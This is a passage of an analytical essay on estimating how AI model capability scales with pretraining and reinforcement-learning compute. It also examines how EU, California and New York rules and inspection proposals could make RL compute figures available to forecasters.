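Participants in a discussion under the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* considered ways to work around the missing figures. One suggested fitting a curve either to GPT-2 through GPT-4, which predate reasoning models, or to open models with known compute. Another had asked OpenAI's o3 to guess an "effective training compute" for each OpenAI model. These guesses are poor data for a regression because o3 may have used published information about the models' capabilities to make them, in which case the fit would partly recover the assumptions behind the guesses.

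Independent estimates cause a different problem. If x is the true logarithm of RL compute and u is a random error in the estimate, a regression on RL compute alone shrinks the slope by the factor

var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Errors in the RL compute estimates scatter the models along the RL axis, so the fitted line covers a wider range of compute with the same range of scores, which makes its slope too shallow. For a true spread of 1 and an error of 0.65, both in log₁₀ units, the slope is multiplied by 1 / (1 + 0.42), or about 0.7, so a true slope of 3 would come out at 2.1. An error of 0.65 is realistic for a closed model, since it is close to what Epoch AI's "likely" label implies.

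Joint growth makes the shrinkage worse. Once pretraining compute is in the regression, only the part of RL compute that doesn't move with pretraining compute helps to estimate c, and all of the error falls on that part. The factor becomes

(1 − ρ²) × var(x) / ((1 − ρ²) × var(x) + var(u))

If log pretraining compute and log RL compute have a correlation of 0.9, the fraction of the true RL slope that the fit recovers drops from 0.7 to 0.31, so a true slope of 3 is estimated as 0.9. Most of the missing effect is added to the slope for pretraining compute, which rises from 5 to 8.7 if the spread of log pretraining compute is 0.5. The curve would still fit the data well, and adding more models would make the estimates more precise without correcting these errors.

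Both formulas assume that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the scores. An error shared by every model, such as one from a common reference model, leaves the slopes unchanged.

### Recipes, saturated tests and short series

The regression also assumes that a given amount of compute has the same effect in every release. Suppose instead that better data and algorithms add two points with each of the three hypothetical releases. Compute then accounts for only 3.5 of the 5.5 points, so the true slopes satisfy 0.5 × b + c = 3.5. Adding a term for the release date won't separate the effect of compute from that of better data and algorithms, because both kinds of compute rise in step with the date.

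Ho and colleagues faced this problem with a single input, total training compute. Because compute and algorithms had improved together, they estimated the effect of compute only within families of models that shared a recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. On their capability scale, the slopes were about 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 per tenfold increase in compute. They used these slopes to estimate how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction, but across the three families it could be anywhere from no reduction to fiftyfold. The LLaMA models were open and had relatively well-documented training compute, and Ho and colleagues had already removed distilled models from their data.

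To measure c in the same way, an analyst would need several models that share a base model and a recipe but differ in the amount of RL. A closed developer normally releases only the final model from an RL run, and by the next release it has usually changed something besides the amount of RL.

Saturated tests also distort the slopes. A common remedy is to fit log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p, instead of the raw score, because the same improvement gains fewer points near 100%. For example, an increase of 0.79 in log-odds raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 95% only to 97.7%. But fitting log-odds magnifies noise near the top. On a 30-question test, going from 15 correct answers to 16 adds 0.13 to the log-odds, while going from 28 to 29 adds 0.73, so one lucky answer near the ceiling can be mistaken for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

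Finally, most developers have released too few suitable models. When Epoch AI tried to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, it couldn't fit even a pretraining curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. It lacked compute estimates for Google's Gemini, and Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model. The two-input regression has three constants, or four with the product term. A four-constant formula will generally fit four releases exactly even if it is wrong, so the close fit isn't evidence that the formula is right.

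### The nearest published fit

A limited search found no published fit to released models with separate terms for pretraining and RL compute, though one may exist. Shen and colleagues fitted their surface to chess runs in which they controlled both inputs.

The closest study of released models is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They pooled 809 models from many developers, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

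log-odds of score = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and were corrected for guessing. The period effects capture progress shared by all developers, and the developer effects capture how much more one company gets from its compute than another. Pooling the developers gives the regression far more data than any one of them could supply, but it assumes the same slope β for all of them.

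On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Among 122 models from major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. Starting from a score of 50%, ten times more compute would take a model to 75% at the first slope and 61% at the second. An analyst who applied the first slope to the higher-compute half would predict more than twice the gain in log-odds that the second slope gives.

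Compute efficiency also varied widely. The fitted developer effects imply that Microsoft used its compute 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Among the major developers' models, after adjusting for company and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it was 186 times as efficient. Specialized training helps most in mathematics, which could explain the wider gap there, but the study has no measure of post-training to test this.

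Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on the models' inference compute. Putting the models back hardly changed the overall breakdown of the variation, although compute became somewhat less dominant at the frontier. Ten models among more than 800 can't change the overall result much. The study therefore shows how score varies with training compute for models with little or no reasoning training, which is one slice of the two-dimensional surface.

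Its results for the most capable models depend heavily on outside estimates. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on figures from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and they put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP. That is about 60 times the figure on Epoch AI's list. The difference changes how they would explain the improvement in top scores from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds:

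| Source of the rise | With their figure for GPT-4.5 | With Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own efficiency | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | about 0 |

The second column keeps their fitted slopes and changes only the compute estimate. With that change, more compute explains about 60% of the rise instead of more than 100%, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks unusually inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates and still found that compute was the main driver of frontier progress. But one uncertain figure can evidently change the explanation of a single model's results, and figures for RL compute are less certain than this one.

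### Matched pairs

An analyst can compare two models that share a base model and differ mainly in RL, instead of fitting all models at once. Both then have the same pretraining compute, so its correlation with RL compute across models does not confound the comparison.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it to compare improvements such as web browsing, better prompts and fine-tuning. If a model trained with compute C scores p without an improvement and p* with it, and C′ is the compute that would have been needed to reach p* without it, then

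compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Epoch AI read C′ off the curve it fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. This produced the gain of about 9 described earlier for o1, at its high thinking setting, on GPQA Diamond. Early reasoning models also showed gains on the order of ten on two mathematics tests.

It is uncertain which models o1 and o3 started from, especially o3, which Epoch AI thinks may well have started from GPT-4.1. For Anthropic, Epoch AI paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Ord later did. Those gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. At its longest thinking setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are hard to use as a before-and-after pair, because V3 already had some of the results of RL through distillation from an earlier version of R1.

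Epoch AI raises another doubt, which is also a problem of omitted inputs. OpenAI improved its algorithms as well as its compute from one GPT model to the next. The fitted curve attributes both improvements to compute, so it is too steep and underestimates how much pretraining compute it would take to match o1's score. If the true slope were two thirds as steep, the gain of 9 would become 9^1.5, or 27. Longer thinking also raised o1's score, and leaving it out makes the gain look too large. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel, so 9 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

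Even an exact gain wouldn't be a slope. In the two-input curve, if RL compute rises by Δ tenfold steps between two models with the same base, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(c × Δ / b)

Δ has no useful value for GPT-4o and o1 because GPT-4o presumably received little or no RL of the kind that produced o1, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Cheng and colleagues left the zero-compute score out of their curve fits for the same reason. Comparing the two models measures how much scores rise from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, but not how steeply they rise with further RL compute.

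Two reasoning models, o1 and o3, make a better pair for this purpose. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the capabilities index. If o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1, c would be 4.4 points per tenfold increase. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is 2.3 to 6.5 points.

That interval covers only errors in the scores. Longer thinking, a newer base model or a better recipe could also have raised o3's score, so 4.4 is more likely to overestimate c than to underestimate it.

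Cursor's Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 avoid some of this uncertainty because they share a pretrained model. But even a perfect pair gives only the average slope between two points at one level of pretraining, so fitting the whole surface would require pairs at several levels.

### Borrowing slopes from open models

Researchers can run the missing experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tan and colleagues did so with the Qwen2.5 series and found that the same form of scaling law held for the base models and the versions Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. They varied both model size and RL compute, so their results give a surface for one open model family's performance in mathematics. Pretraining compute varied only with model size.

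An analyst can't carry such a surface over to a closed developer unchanged. The height depends on the developer's efficiency, which varied so widely in the study of 809 models. It is more reasonable to borrow only the exchange rate r = c/b and to take everything else from the closed developer's own scores. In the three-release example, those scores establish that b + 2c = 11. Adding an exchange rate gives both slopes:

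b = 11 / (1 + 2r) and c = r × b

In the chess experiments, ten times more RL had the same effect as 1.7 to 3.7 times more pretraining, so r is between 0.23 and 0.57. The slope c is then between 1.7 and 2.9, and the prediction for a model with the same pretraining and ten times more RL is between 112.7 and 113.9. The three pairs of slopes in the original example gave predictions from 111 to 116.

This is the most promising way to get a surface for a closed developer, but it requires strong assumptions. The closed developer's recipe must have the same exchange rate as the open one. A difference as large as the one Epoch AI cites between ScaleRL and GRPO would more than double r if the effect of pretraining stayed the same. The exchange rate must also hold at much greater scale. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope for training compute alone more than halved between smaller and larger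 models, so the effect of RL may also change with size.

The two developers would also have to train on similar tasks. Open experiments tend to use mathematics problems because the answers are easy to check, while a closed developer may spend much of its RL compute on programming or office work. An exchange rate estimated from mathematics experiments would then be too high for a mathematics test and might be too low for a programming test. On a broad index, these errors could partly cancel, but the analyst wouldn't know by how much.

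An analyst could test the method by using one open developer's exchange rate to predict another's scores. The second developer must have published its RL compute and not have trained on data from the first one's models. DeepSeek and Nvidia have both published GPU-hours for RL, but Nvidia trained its model partly on data from DeepSeek's R1. A successful prediction between these two would therefore be weak evidence that the method works for an independent developer.

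### Inferring capability from test scores

Much of the fitting in observational scaling laws doesn't use the compute axis. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to extract underlying factors from models' scores on standard tests. The method finds the weighted combination of tests on which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. They then fitted a sigmoid that predicts the score on a harder task from these factors.

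For a new model, the analyst needs only its standard test scores. Ruan and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4 without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scaling laws of this kind predicted more accurately than conventional ones based on compute or parameter counts.

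The method achieves that accuracy by predicting one score from other scores rather than from compute, so it works only for models that already exist. To forecast an unreleased model, the analyst has to go back to the family's straight line against pretraining compute, which is only one slice of the two-dimensional curve.

The additional factors suggest a way to get more. If RL raises some scores much more than others, the pattern of a model's scores might show how much RL it had. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 4 points in mathematics and 5 in general knowledge, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6 and 1. A new model has gained 8 points in mathematics and 3.5 in knowledge. Then

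4 × (pretraining steps) + 6 × (RL steps) = 8

5 × (pretraining steps) + 1 × (RL steps) = 3.5

The only solution is half a tenfold step of pretraining compute and one full tenfold step of RL compute. An outsider who knew the four coefficients could recover both amounts from test scores alone.

There is some evidence that later training leaves a recognizable pattern in benchmark scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared official base models with the best later-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models were close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions.

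But supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions also produces that pattern by raising mathematics scores, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed. The equations would assign such a model a large amount of RL compute that its developer never used.

The factors found so far don't correspond to the two kinds of compute. In Zhang and colleagues' data, three factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the largest rose clearly with pretraining compute. The other two might reflect RL, but the analysis doesn't show that they do. Ho and colleagues describe another analysis, by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which the second factor was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the profile is typical of Anthropic's models. It appears to reflect what one company chose to train for rather than how much compute it used.

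Estimating the four coefficients would still require models whose pretraining and RL compute are known. Observational laws measure capability consistently across developers, so they can supply the score in the regression, but they don't provide the missing compute figures.

### Bounds in place of point estimates

When the data can't determine a slope, an analyst can report every value the data allow. In the three-release example, the scores require b + 2c = 11. If the analyst also assumes that neither kind of compute makes a model worse, c must lie between 0 and 5.5, and the model with unchanged pretraining and ten times more RL must score between 111 and 116.5. This range is much wider than the one from borrowing an exchange rate, but it needs almost no assumptions beyond the form of the curve.

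Measurement error also allows a range. Regressing score on estimated RL compute gives a slope that is too shallow. Regressing estimated RL compute on score, then turning the result around, gives one that is too steep, because it treats all the scatter as error in the compute estimates. The true slope lies between them, whatever the size of the error, as long as the error is random. For a true slope of 3, a spread of 1, an error of 0.65 and scores that scatter by 2 points, the limits are

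lower limit = 3 × 0.70 ≈ 2.1

upper limit = 3 + 2² / (3 × 1²) ≈ 4.3

If pretraining compute is in the regression and has a correlation of 0.9 with RL compute, the limits widen to 0.9 and 10. These limits assume an unlimited number of models, and a small sample would add uncertainty. The data could then show that RL compute helps, but could barely narrow down the size of the effect.

A direct comparison can sometimes put a limit on the compute-equivalent gain without a fitted curve, and Davidson and colleagues often used one. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

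The same reasoning applies to o1, which outscores GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. If o1 started from GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5's recipe was at least as efficient as GPT-4o's, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by at least the ratio of GPT-4.5's to GPT-4o's. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, a ratio of 1.7. Using the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5 instead gives a ratio between 2.4 and about 10. The lower limit is much weaker than the fitted curve's estimate of 9, and it still includes the effect of longer thinking, but it doesn't depend on the shape of a sigmoid.

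Zhang and colleagues estimated upper limits on scores instead of slopes. For each test, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute don't exceed, whatever later training those models received. Their fitting method penalizes each point a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point below it, which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated limit was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

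To see how long such limits last, they divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On those four, pretraining compute alone was enough to predict how high a model was likely to score, even as developers changed their later training.

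Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept exceeding the old limit. The limit rose much more for models with a lot of pretraining compute than for small ones. This could be because RL improves better base models more, as in the chess experiments, but better training data or distillation could produce the same pattern. In a separate fit by model size and release date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test between the earliest and latest models, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

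The method gives an upper limit along the pretraining axis, and an analyst could turn it into a range by fitting a lower limit the same way. The method doesn't include RL compute, so any effect of RL shows up as a shift in the curve over time. Most of the models are open, and a closed developer with a better training recipe could exceed the limit at the same pretraining compute. An outsider could still use the limit to judge whether a forecast of the next model's score on a knowledge test is plausible, but for mathematics, where RL has the largest effect, the limit is likely to be out of date by the time that model appears.

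## What reporting rules and inspections could add

A developer knows how much compute its reinforcement learning (RL) took, so a law could require it to report the figure. The European Union, California and New York already use training compute to help decide which AI developers have safety duties, but none of their laws makes RL compute public.

### How the laws count reinforcement learning

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate this compute. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

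The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex on compute lists pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning but doesn't name RL. RL updates clearly count, because the total must include any compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. Rollouts almost certainly count too. A provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A group of rollouts that the algorithm discards is a very similar case.

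Providers may leave out failed experiments, the training of reward models and the training of any parent model used in distillation. The exemption for parent models could remove a lot of RL compute from the total. DeepSeek, for example, used rollouts from R1-Zero as starting examples for R1. R1 was too small to reach the EU threshold, but a developer that followed the same procedure with a larger model could argue that its version of R1-Zero was a parent model. Excluding R1-Zero would have left out about 70% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek spent on RL.

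The provider reports its compute total to the European Commission, to two significant figures, and describes how it estimated the figure. It files this through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Outside analysts therefore never see it.

Even the Commission may not learn how much RL the finished model received. A provider should estimate its total training compute before the main pretraining run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass the threshold. The provider may not have decided by then how long to continue RL. Later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, the two would be one model under the guidelines. GPT-4o's pretraining alone probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding RL wouldn't have crossed the threshold a second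 time.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still ask, and providers must keep their technical documentation up to date and supply it on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, such as o3 and Grok 4. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright. Nothing in that description suggests that the Office asked for compute by training stage.

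California's SB 53 is clearer about RL. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, expressly includes compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". But the law uses this total only to decide who is covered. A developer must publish a report with a new model that gives details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include a compute figure. An outsider who knows that a model is covered can infer at most that its total exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

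New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it uses compute to decide who is covered but does not require developers to publish how much compute they use.

These laws are harder to apply when one company pretrains a model and another applies RL to it. In California, it is unsettled whether the second company must count the first company's compute. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that if that compute counts, a company such as Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer by fine-tuning an open model for customer service. If it doesn't, the law might not cover a company such as Cursor, even when it offers a model close to the frontier.

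The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model comes closest to treating post-training separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the company has to compare its own training compute with the original's. Cursor's Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more compute than its pretraining, would be well above that threshold if another company had pretrained the base model. A company that does both stages itself doesn't have to make this comparison.

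Either threshold could change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. Raising it would spare smaller developers some paperwork, but the Commission would receive fewer figures. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would no longer have to report a model like GPT-5, estimated at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the basis of compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions, and has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders will find this difficult to verify for any model that passes the threshold because of its RL compute.

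### What a single total leaves out

Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Here are two ways it could have divided the compute:

| | Mostly pretraining | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| RL compute (FLOP) | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total after ten times more RL | 10.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 × 10²⁵ |
| Increase in total | 1.75 times | 5.5 times |

Either model could be better. On the simplest two-input curve, the second model gains 0.78 × c from its extra RL and loses 0.26 × b from its smaller pretraining run, so it scores higher only if c is more than about a third of b. The chess experiments gave ratios of c to b from 0.23 to 0.57, which fall on both sides of that threshold.

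The forecasts for the next model differ more. The first developer can increase its RL compute tenfold by adding 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same addition increases the second developer's RL compute only 2.5-fold. At 3 points per tenfold increase, the first developer gains 3 points and the second gains 1.2. An analyst who saw only that both totals rose from 6 × 10²⁵ to 10.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not tell these cases apart.

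Subtracting a good estimate of pretraining compute from the declared total wouldn't reliably give the RL compute, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For a total of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that margin is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the first model's RL compute.

### A separate limit for post-training

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that includes a separate limit for post-training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Without the second limit, a developer could considerably improve a powerful existing model with little compute.

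The limit on training runs would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on post-training would have allowed R1-Zero's run, which took at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The estimate for o3 ranges from 8 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so o3 probably, but not certainly, exceeded the post-training limit.

Inspectors would first need to agree on a counting method. Depending on utilization, the RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra could have been well under the limit or right at it. The parties would also have to decide whether several shorter runs on the same model counted as one. If each run counted separately, a developer could stay under the limit by stopping and restarting.

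The separate measurement is the part of the proposal that is useful for forecasting, and it doesn't require a ban. Lawmakers could add it to the existing laws by requiring two totals instead of one. But a report under a treaty would probably go to inspectors, so outside analysts wouldn't benefit unless the parties agreed to publish some of it.

### Telling reinforcement learning from other work

An inspector checking a declaration would find RL harder to recognize than pretraining. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, exchanging large amounts of data to compute each update. In RL, many of the chips generate text, as they also do when serving customers.

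Under the 8N rule, generation accounts for a quarter of RL's arithmetic, but its share of chip time can be much larger. If chips run at 5% of their peak speed while generating and 30% while updating, generation takes two thirds of the GPU-hours. Most of the hardware would appear to be running ordinary inference.

That hardware doesn't all have to be in one place, either. When a developer pretrains across several sites, the sites have to keep exchanging parameter updates. A site that only generates rollouts just needs to receive the latest model from time to time and send back text. For a model the size of R1, stored in 8-bit form, each new copy is about 670 gigabytes, while a returned batch of 512 rollouts with 9,000 tokens each is less than 20 megabytes, at four bytes per token. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of schedules showed that the generators can also tolerate some delay. An inspector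 who looked only for a single huge cluster could therefore miss most of an RL run.

Unlike chips serving customers, chips generating attempts for an RL run receive new parameters every few minutes or hours, try the same problem many times, and send their output to a training cluster. An RL run can also continue at a steady rate, while customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day. None of these signs is conclusive on its own, because generating synthetic data or running large evaluations also involves repeated attempts and steady demand, and a developer could disguise the timing by mixing RL work with customer traffic. The regular arrival of new parameters is probably the best sign, but seeing it requires access to the developer's network.

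The best-known technical proposal for checking training is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under it, chips would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep enough information to show how training had produced them. An inspector could then rerun short parts of the training and check whether the results matched the saved records.

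An inspector could check RL updates this way if the developer kept the rollouts and their rewards. Checking the rollouts is harder because the model picks tokens partly at random, and even with the same random choices, rounding errors can lead to a different token and then a different answer. An inspector might instead calculate how probable each saved token was under the recorded model. That would show whether the rollouts were plausible, but not how many others the developer had generated and thrown away.

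What an inspection needs to detect depends on its purpose. Treaty inspectors have to catch developers who hide a run, so they need ways to find RL on chips that supposedly serve customers. A forecaster only needs honest figures from developers that have agreed to report. An auditor could check those figures by comparing the declared compute with job records and chip-hours.

The EU's existing powers are closer to this kind of audit. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a recent amendment also lets the AI Office carry out inspections. However, the new powers appear to cover AI systems built on general-purpose models, not the training of those models.

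### Which disclosures would help most

Reporting compute by training stage would help most because it would replace the input with the largest error. That error badly distorts the estimated RL slope when RL and pretraining compute grow together. As in the earlier regression example, the table assumes a true RL slope of 3 points, a spread of 1 in log RL compute and a correlation of 0.9 with pretraining compute.

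| Source of the RL figure | Error in log₁₀ units | Fitted slope for RL |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate of a closed model | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Published range, threefold from end to end | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| Declaration accurate to about 30% | 0.11 | 2.8 |

Even a rough declaration would recover most of the slope. The published range works almost as well as the more exact figure, so developers wouldn't have to reveal their precise compute. But this assumes that every developer counts RL in the same way, and a declaration would remove only the bias. With ten models and scores that scatter by 2 points, the standard error of the slope would still be about 1.5 points, because the two kinds of compute would still be correlated.

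Scores from intermediate checkpoints, versions of the model saved during RL, would deal with that problem. The checkpoints share a base model and a recipe, so pretraining compute is constant. Suppose a developer tested its model after 1%, 10% and 100% of its RL compute. If each score had a margin of error of 1.5 points, the slope between the first and last would be accurate to within about 1.1 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. The developer could report this slope without giving any figure in FLOP, because it depends only on ratios of compute. OpenAI's chart for o1 came close to such a disclosure but lacked axis figures and token counts.

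I rank checkpoints second because the slope from one run can mislead an analyst about the next model. Khatri and colleagues found that settings with a higher ceiling often start more slowly, so an early checkpoint from a long run may score lower than a model the developer planned to train with only that much compute. The slope within the run would then be steeper than the slope between finished models. The analyst would also need to know how much RL the next model received, which the checkpoints don't show.

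Third, developers could report each model's scores before and after RL. Analysts would then have a matched pair for every release and wouldn't have to guess which base model the developer used. The scores would show how much the whole RL stage added, but not how the gain depends on compute. They are easy to provide, however, and across several releases with known RL compute they would show whether better base models gain more.

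Token budgets come last only because outsiders can already count tokens when they test a released model. Token counts are essential for unreleased versions, because RL also changes how many tokens a model uses to reason. Any rule that requires checkpoint or before-and-after scores should therefore require token counts too.

### Reasons for secrecy and ways around it

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold these figures. A rival that knew how a company divided its compute among training stages, and how much each stage improved the model, could copy that division without paying for the experiments behind it. Scores from checkpoints would also show whether a training method was close to the limit of what it could achieve. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training compute and training method.

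The commercial argument against disclosure is strongest for a new model and weakens as the model ages. DeepSeek published R1's GPU-hours months after releasing the model, and the figures still corrected Epoch AI's estimate by a factor of about ten. A rule could let developers wait to report a model's compute until they had released its successor. Forecasts of the next model would have to rely on older data, but analysts could estimate past slopes properly.

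The safety argument is less convincing for the compute split alone. Someone who knows that RL used a third of a model's compute still doesn't know how to build the model. But a government could use that figure to judge how far a foreign developer had progressed, which is one reason a company or its own government might object to disclosing it. California lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. If the state required compute figures in these reports, developers could probably redact many of them on the same grounds.

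Confidential reporting avoids most of these objections. The Commission has a secure channel and already asks for much of the relevant information when a provider disputes its model's classification as a systemic risk. The provider should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. Asking every provider above the threshold how much compute it used in each training stage would be a modest extension, and would let the Commission fit the curve itself.

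It could also publish the slopes without the underlying data. Similarly, California must publish anonymized and aggregated reports on safety incidents from 2027. But there may be many incidents to aggregate, while only a handful of companies train the largest models. With three or four developers in the sample, each could remove its own figures from a published average and learn a good deal about the others. Outsiders would learn more from broad ranges for individual models, published after a delay, and developers would know exactly what they were disclosing.
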